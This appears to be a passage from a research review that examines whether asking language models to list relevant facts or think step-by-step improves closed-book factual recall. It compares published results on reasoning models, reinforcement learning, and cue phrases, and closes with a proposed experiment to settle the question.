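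Chen and colleagues similarly used CONNER to choose among five passages that ChatGPT wrote for each question, keeping the one with the best combined score for factuality, relevance, coherence and informativeness. Helpfulness rose from 0.146 to 0.209, but the share of valid answers rose only from 43.45% to 44.28%. The correct answer became more probable, but rarely by enough to change the reply. CONNER doesn't need a reference answer, but it needs a source of evidence to score factuality and trained models to score the other qualities.

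Vera, the 2023 filter for GPT-3's statements, works without a search, but it is still separate from GPT-3 and checks common sense rather than names and dates.

### Training the writer or the reader

A model can also learn to write better facts. Liu and colleagues trained Rainier to do this and kept the answering model unchanged during training, so that Rainier would learn to write facts that help models in general. Its statements improved the answers of a model four times its size.

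This approach requires questions with known answers during training but no checker afterwards. However, the reward measures usefulness, not truth, so a false statement that happens to lead to the right answer also earns it. The same is true of the reward that Ying and colleagues used in 2026.

Lee and colleagues instead trained the model that reads the text. They rewarded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for right answers and for picking out the helpful information in a prompt full of distractors. With look-alike distractors, its average score on 11 tests rose from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding right answers alone raised it to 31.5, so most of the gain came from that. A better prompt raised it only to 25.0.

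A user who can't train a model or search the web can still have a fresh instance delete irrelevant statements, since the R1-Distill models were good at recognising irrelevant text when asked. They were poor at recognising incorrect reasoning, and did worse at that than at solving the problems from scratch. A model that doesn't know the answer is therefore unlikely to notice the false fact that misleads it. Chain-of-verification partly avoids this problem by asking about each fact in a separate prompt, but it can correct only the facts that the model gets right when asked about them alone.

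## Whether the instruction still helps models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a trace before it replies. On factual questions the trace usually already contains related facts, as it did for the question about the tenth king of Nepal, so telling the model to list relevant facts often means asking it to repeat what it has just done.

A reasoning trace also changes where the list falls. In a one-prompt design, the list usually comes straight after the question, but a model that reasons first writes its trace before the list and may have settled on an answer by then. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, looked for this in gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. When it got a question from SimpleQA wrong at its highest reasoning effort, the wrong answer first appeared 17.2% of the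 way through the trace on average. A list written after the trace is therefore more likely to support that answer than to change it.

### What "think step-by-step" adds to recall

In early 2026, Ma and Hewitt tested a more general instruction, "Think step-by-step", on four reasoning models answering questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They compared a prompt for only a final answer with one that added this instruction. In a third condition, they forced the three open models to leave the reasoning trace empty.

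Ma and Hewitt scored the replies with a measure they call extracted recall. They had GPT-5-mini pick out the one answer that each reply stated most confidently, with an instruction not to correct it, and then checked whether that extract contained an answer from the key. Exact match would reject "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" when the key is "Leonardo da Vinci", and accepting any reply that contains the right name would reward a model for listing many guesses. The table shows extracted recall in percent, with a dash where there is no result.

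| Model | TriviaQA, empty trace | TriviaQA, ordinary trace | TriviaQA, with instruction | Natural Questions, empty trace | Natural Questions, ordinary trace | Natural Questions, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 | 60.1 | 61.2 | 24.6 | 30.7 | 32.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 | 55.1 | 56.1 | 23.1 | 28.0 | 28.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
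| GPT-5.2 | – | 90.8 | 91.5 | – | 57.0 | 58.1 |

The instruction raised recall in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 percentage points on average, and four of the gains were statistically significant. Leaving the reasoning trace empty lowered recall by 6.9 points on average. Most of the gain in recall from reasoning therefore comes without the instruction.

Ma and Hewitt conclude that the models don't reason as well as they could on knowledge questions, because developers train them to reason on mathematics and code. As evidence, they point out that the same instruction slightly lowered the three open models' scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. But the instruction raised the score of GPT-5.2, the strongest model, from 90.4% to 91.6% on MATH, a gain of 1.2 points compared with 0.7 on TriviaQA.

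The MATH scores also cast some doubt on whether the empty trace stopped the models from reasoning in writing. With an empty trace, R1-Distill scored 65.5%, slightly better than with an ordinary one, and Olmo still scored 71.6%. Small models can hardly solve that many competition problems without writing out any steps, so they probably did so in the visible reply. If they also wrote out related facts there when answering trivia questions, the 6.9-point drop understates how much writing first helps.

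### Step-by-step prompts on other kinds of question

The small gain fits research on step-by-step prompts in general. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answering from 110 papers. On average, chain of thought added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without.

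They found the same pattern when they tested 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the reply. Chain of thought made little or no difference on CommonsenseQA, the source of much of the early evidence for fact lists. StrategyQA was an exception, with a consistent gain for 10 of the 14 models. Its questions rely on unstated facts, so it is also among the tests most likely to benefit from a fact list.

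Sprague and colleagues explain the pattern by separating planning from execution. In a word problem, a model first turns the text into equations and then solves them, and chain of thought helped mostly with the solving. Recalling who wrote a book involves no such solving step. But their results are limited evidence about closed-book recall, because the knowledge tasks in the papers they collected usually supplied documents, and most of their own datasets offered answer options. They also tested only models from 2024 or earlier.

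Preet and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models. Five of their eight prompting techniques ask for reasoning. One is the "step by step" instruction, another tells the model to gather information and make a plan, and a third has it recall three related questions and answer them first, which comes close to asking for facts. On the eight model setups with reasoning off, all five beat the plain question, which scored 48.27%, by 3.9 to 4.7 points. Recalling related questions did best, but the differences among the five were too small to be significant.

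On the four models with reasoning on, the same five techniques scored 0.1 to 0.5 points below the plain question, which is no real difference. The background document, the technique most like a fact list, was the only one that clearly did harm. Preet and colleagues suggest this is because the other techniques only add an instruction, while this one has the model answer from a document it wrote, which can be wrong.

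Turning on reasoning affected scores far more than changing the wording of the prompt did. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 61.20% to 73.94%, but Claude Sonnet 4's only from 68.11% to 70.22%.

A step-by-step prompt can also lower a reasoning model's score. On one planning task, *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the prompt helped GPT-5-Thinking but hurt GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the longer prompts, GPT-5-mini much more often declined to give a solution or asked for clarification.

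### The direct answer may contain reasoning

All these gains depend on what the model does when asked to answer directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing prevented the model from writing out its reasoning in the "direct" answer. They asked 29 open models for direct answers in several ways. Even when the prompt forbade writing out any reasoning, the models wrote more than 16 tokens about a third of the time.

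The researchers then built a stricter baseline by writing the opening of the answer for the model and stopping it after 16 more tokens, which left no room to work through the problem. On 398 competition problems, chain of thought gained Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, 2.7 points over the answers it gave on request and 16.0 points over the forced answers.

If models also write down related facts when a prompt asks only for an answer, comparisons with direct answering understate how much a fact list helps. It is less certain that models do this on knowledge questions. On HotpotQA, with the relevant passages supplied, chain of thought added a median of only 0.7 points, and long replies were often just long names.

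The problem is harder to avoid with the newest models. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and reject requests to turn reasoning off. An evaluator can still ask these models for a short answer, but they produce a reasoning trace first.

### More thinking, and the same facts

An instruction to list facts also resembles a request to think for longer, and Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested the effect of longer thinking directly. They ran 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three sets of closed-book questions at several lengths of reasoning. The prompt told most of the models to answer only if they were sure. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA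 when their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the lower limit had often cut off their reasoning. Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

Longer reasoning also made some models answer questions they should have declined. For gpt-oss-20b, wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 points between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one trace about an award, the model made up supporting details as it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was the wrong year.

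Zhao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the flat accuracy. A trained model is fixed, so anything it writes is only a reworking of what its weights contain. If *A* is the true answer to an arbitrary question, such as someone's birthday, *M* the trained model and *T* the text it writes, then

*I*(*A*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The same limit applies to a fact list. But it is a limit on what a model has stored, and strong models are still well short of it in what they recall, as GPT-5 was with Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia facts. The theory therefore leaves room for a better way of prompting recall, and the experiments show that simply thinking for longer isn't one.

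The facts a model recalls may also be one-sided. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) used questions that assume a claim is true, as "Why does garlic cure colds?" does. Models with reasoning were 2–11% more accurate on average than those without. But in their traces they recalled evidence for the claim whether it was true or false, and they were less likely to stay neutral. Asking for facts on both sides might avoid the one-sided list that a request for "relevant" facts could easily produce.

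### Training a model to recall better

Ma and Hewitt also tried to improve the traces through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and so makes similar outputs more likely. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA. An exact match earned 1 point, a longer reply that contained the answer earned 0.5, and a wrong reply earned nothing. A reply without the required tags lost 0.1. The content of the trace did not affect the reward.

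For each question, the model made eight attempts, and the training compared each attempt's score with the average of the eight. If two attempts earn 1 point and six earn nothing, the average is 0.25. The training then makes the two right attempts, including their traces, more likely in proportion to 0.75, and the six wrong ones less likely in proportion to 0.25. The table shows the results in percent. Extracted recall doesn't apply to StrategyQA because it has only yes-or-no answers.

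| Test | Exact match before | Exact match after | Extracted recall before | Extracted recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| StrategyQA | 71.5 | 74.5 | – | – |

Much of the improvement in exact match came from learning to reply with a bare name, so extracted recall is the better measure. It rose by 9.9 points on TriviaQA, less than half as much on Natural Questions, and about a fifth as much on HotpotQA. The 0.6-point rise on SimpleQA could be due to chance. The TriviaQA gain was still much larger than the 1.1 points the same model had gained there from the instruction. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful traces raised recall on TriviaQA by 3.7 points.

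The trained model's reasoning doesn't seem better to a reader. Its TriviaQA traces grew from an average of 94 tokens to 107, but neither of the two examples here is a useful list of facts. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then settled on "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model's whole trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." On a question about a dam, the trained model guessed Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before returning to Mexico, which was right.

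*Beyond Reasoning* suggests that a reasoning trace may not be necessary for this kind of gain. Its three small models trained on TriviaQA without writing any reasoning, and their accuracy rose by 9.3 points on average, close to Ma and Hewitt's 9.9. The models and scoring differ, so the match is partly luck. On SimpleQA, this training brought no meaningful improvement either.

Adding "think step-by-step" to the trained GPT-OSS-20B still raised extracted recall by 0.6 points on TriviaQA and 1.6 on Natural Questions, but exact match fell by 1.5 and 3.1 points, respectively. The instruction therefore also made the model slightly worse at giving a bare answer.

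### Meaning or association

If five differently worded prompts work equally well, their wording may matter less than it seems. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They took Olmo-3-7B, an open model with published training data, at the end of its main training. They then trained it on another 10 billion tokens of text, in which they had replaced every "step by step" with "duck duck goose". Finally, they gave the model mathematics problems with the instruction "Think step by step" or "Think duck duck goose". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

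| Test | Training text | "Think step by step" | "Think duck duck goose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | Original | 12.2 | 6.4 |
| Competition problems | Edited | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| School word problems | Original | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| School word problems | Edited | 16.0 | 18.8 |

After the edit, the meaningless phrase worked about as well as the real one. Appearing before worked solutions in the training text was enough to give it this effect. The real phrase kept its effect, presumably because it had already appeared many times in the model's earlier training.

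An even smaller cue worked the same way. The word "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's training data, and starting the model's reply with a paragraph break and "Okay" raised its score on competition problems from 42% to 78%. Wang and colleagues also replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the 10 billion tokens. When they started replies with "Chicken", a model trained on the original text got 2.4% right and a model trained on the edited text got 37.2%. The model trained on the edited text still used "chicken" for a bird or a food elsewhere.

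These are strong results about what an association can do, but they come from a base model tested on mathematics and coding. Both instructions also kept the meaningful word "Think". Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, whose training data may contain fewer such traces.

The results fit "think step by step" better than a request for facts. "Think step by step" doesn't specify what to write, so it can work purely as a signal that a worked solution follows. "List five facts about magnifying glasses" must work at least partly through its meaning, or the list would be about something else. Association could still affect the quality of the facts, since a phrase that usually precedes encyclopedia text in the training data may bring out more accurate statements than one that usually precedes advertising copy. Sun and colleagues made a similar argument about recited passages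 in 2022.

A reasoning model starts reasoning on its own, so a signal to start adds little. That would explain why Preet and colleagues' five reasoning prompts all stopped helping once reasoning was turned on.

### What developers advise

According to *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025), OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5 favours short, task-focused instructions, whereas long and sometimes unnatural prompts helped earlier models. Following that advice, a user would ask GPT-5 the question without first asking it to list relevant facts, unless they wanted the facts as part of the answer.

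GPT-5 launched with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and OpenAI's description of the system lists the phrase "think hard about this" among the things that could influence the choice. In a system like that, an instruction can change the answer by changing which model writes it. If a comparison of prompts doesn't fix the model, a difference attributed to the wording may be due to a switch of model.

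### The experiment that would settle it

No published study seems to have plainly told a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026 to list facts and compared the result with filler of the same length. Preet and colleagues' test of background documents comes closest, but it used multiple-choice questions and had no filler. Gekhman and colleagues had the right controls, but their facts came from reasoning traces. A direct test would keep those controls and have the model write the list on request.

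It would need closed-book questions and a model that can run with reasoning on or off. Every question would go through six conditions.

| Text before the answer | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| None | direct answering | the trace alone |
| Filler as long as the list | extra computation | extra computation on top of the trace |
| Fact list written on request | extra computation and facts | facts on top of the trace |

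The difference between the bottom two rows is the effect of the facts. If it is several points with reasoning off and close to zero with reasoning on, the reasoning trace already provides the benefit of the list. If it stays positive with reasoning on, the instruction brings out facts missing from the trace.

With reasoning off, the evaluator should start the answer for the model and cut it short, as Ariel and colleagues did. Otherwise the model may write its own facts in every row, which could spoil the result. The scoring must also use the model's last answer. Preet and colleagues found that when a prompt had the model answer related questions first, scoring the first answer in the reply lowered measured accuracy from 52.96% to 22.50%.

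The test also has to be large, because the likely effect is small. If two prompts lead to different results on 10% of *n* questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(0.10/*n*), or 1 percentage point for 1,000 questions. A gain would then have to reach about 2 points to be significant. Detecting a gain of 0.8 points, the size Ma and Hewitt found for "think step-by-step", would take about 6,000 questions. For flagship models that always reason, only the right-hand column can be tested, but that column is also the one that matters to most of their users.
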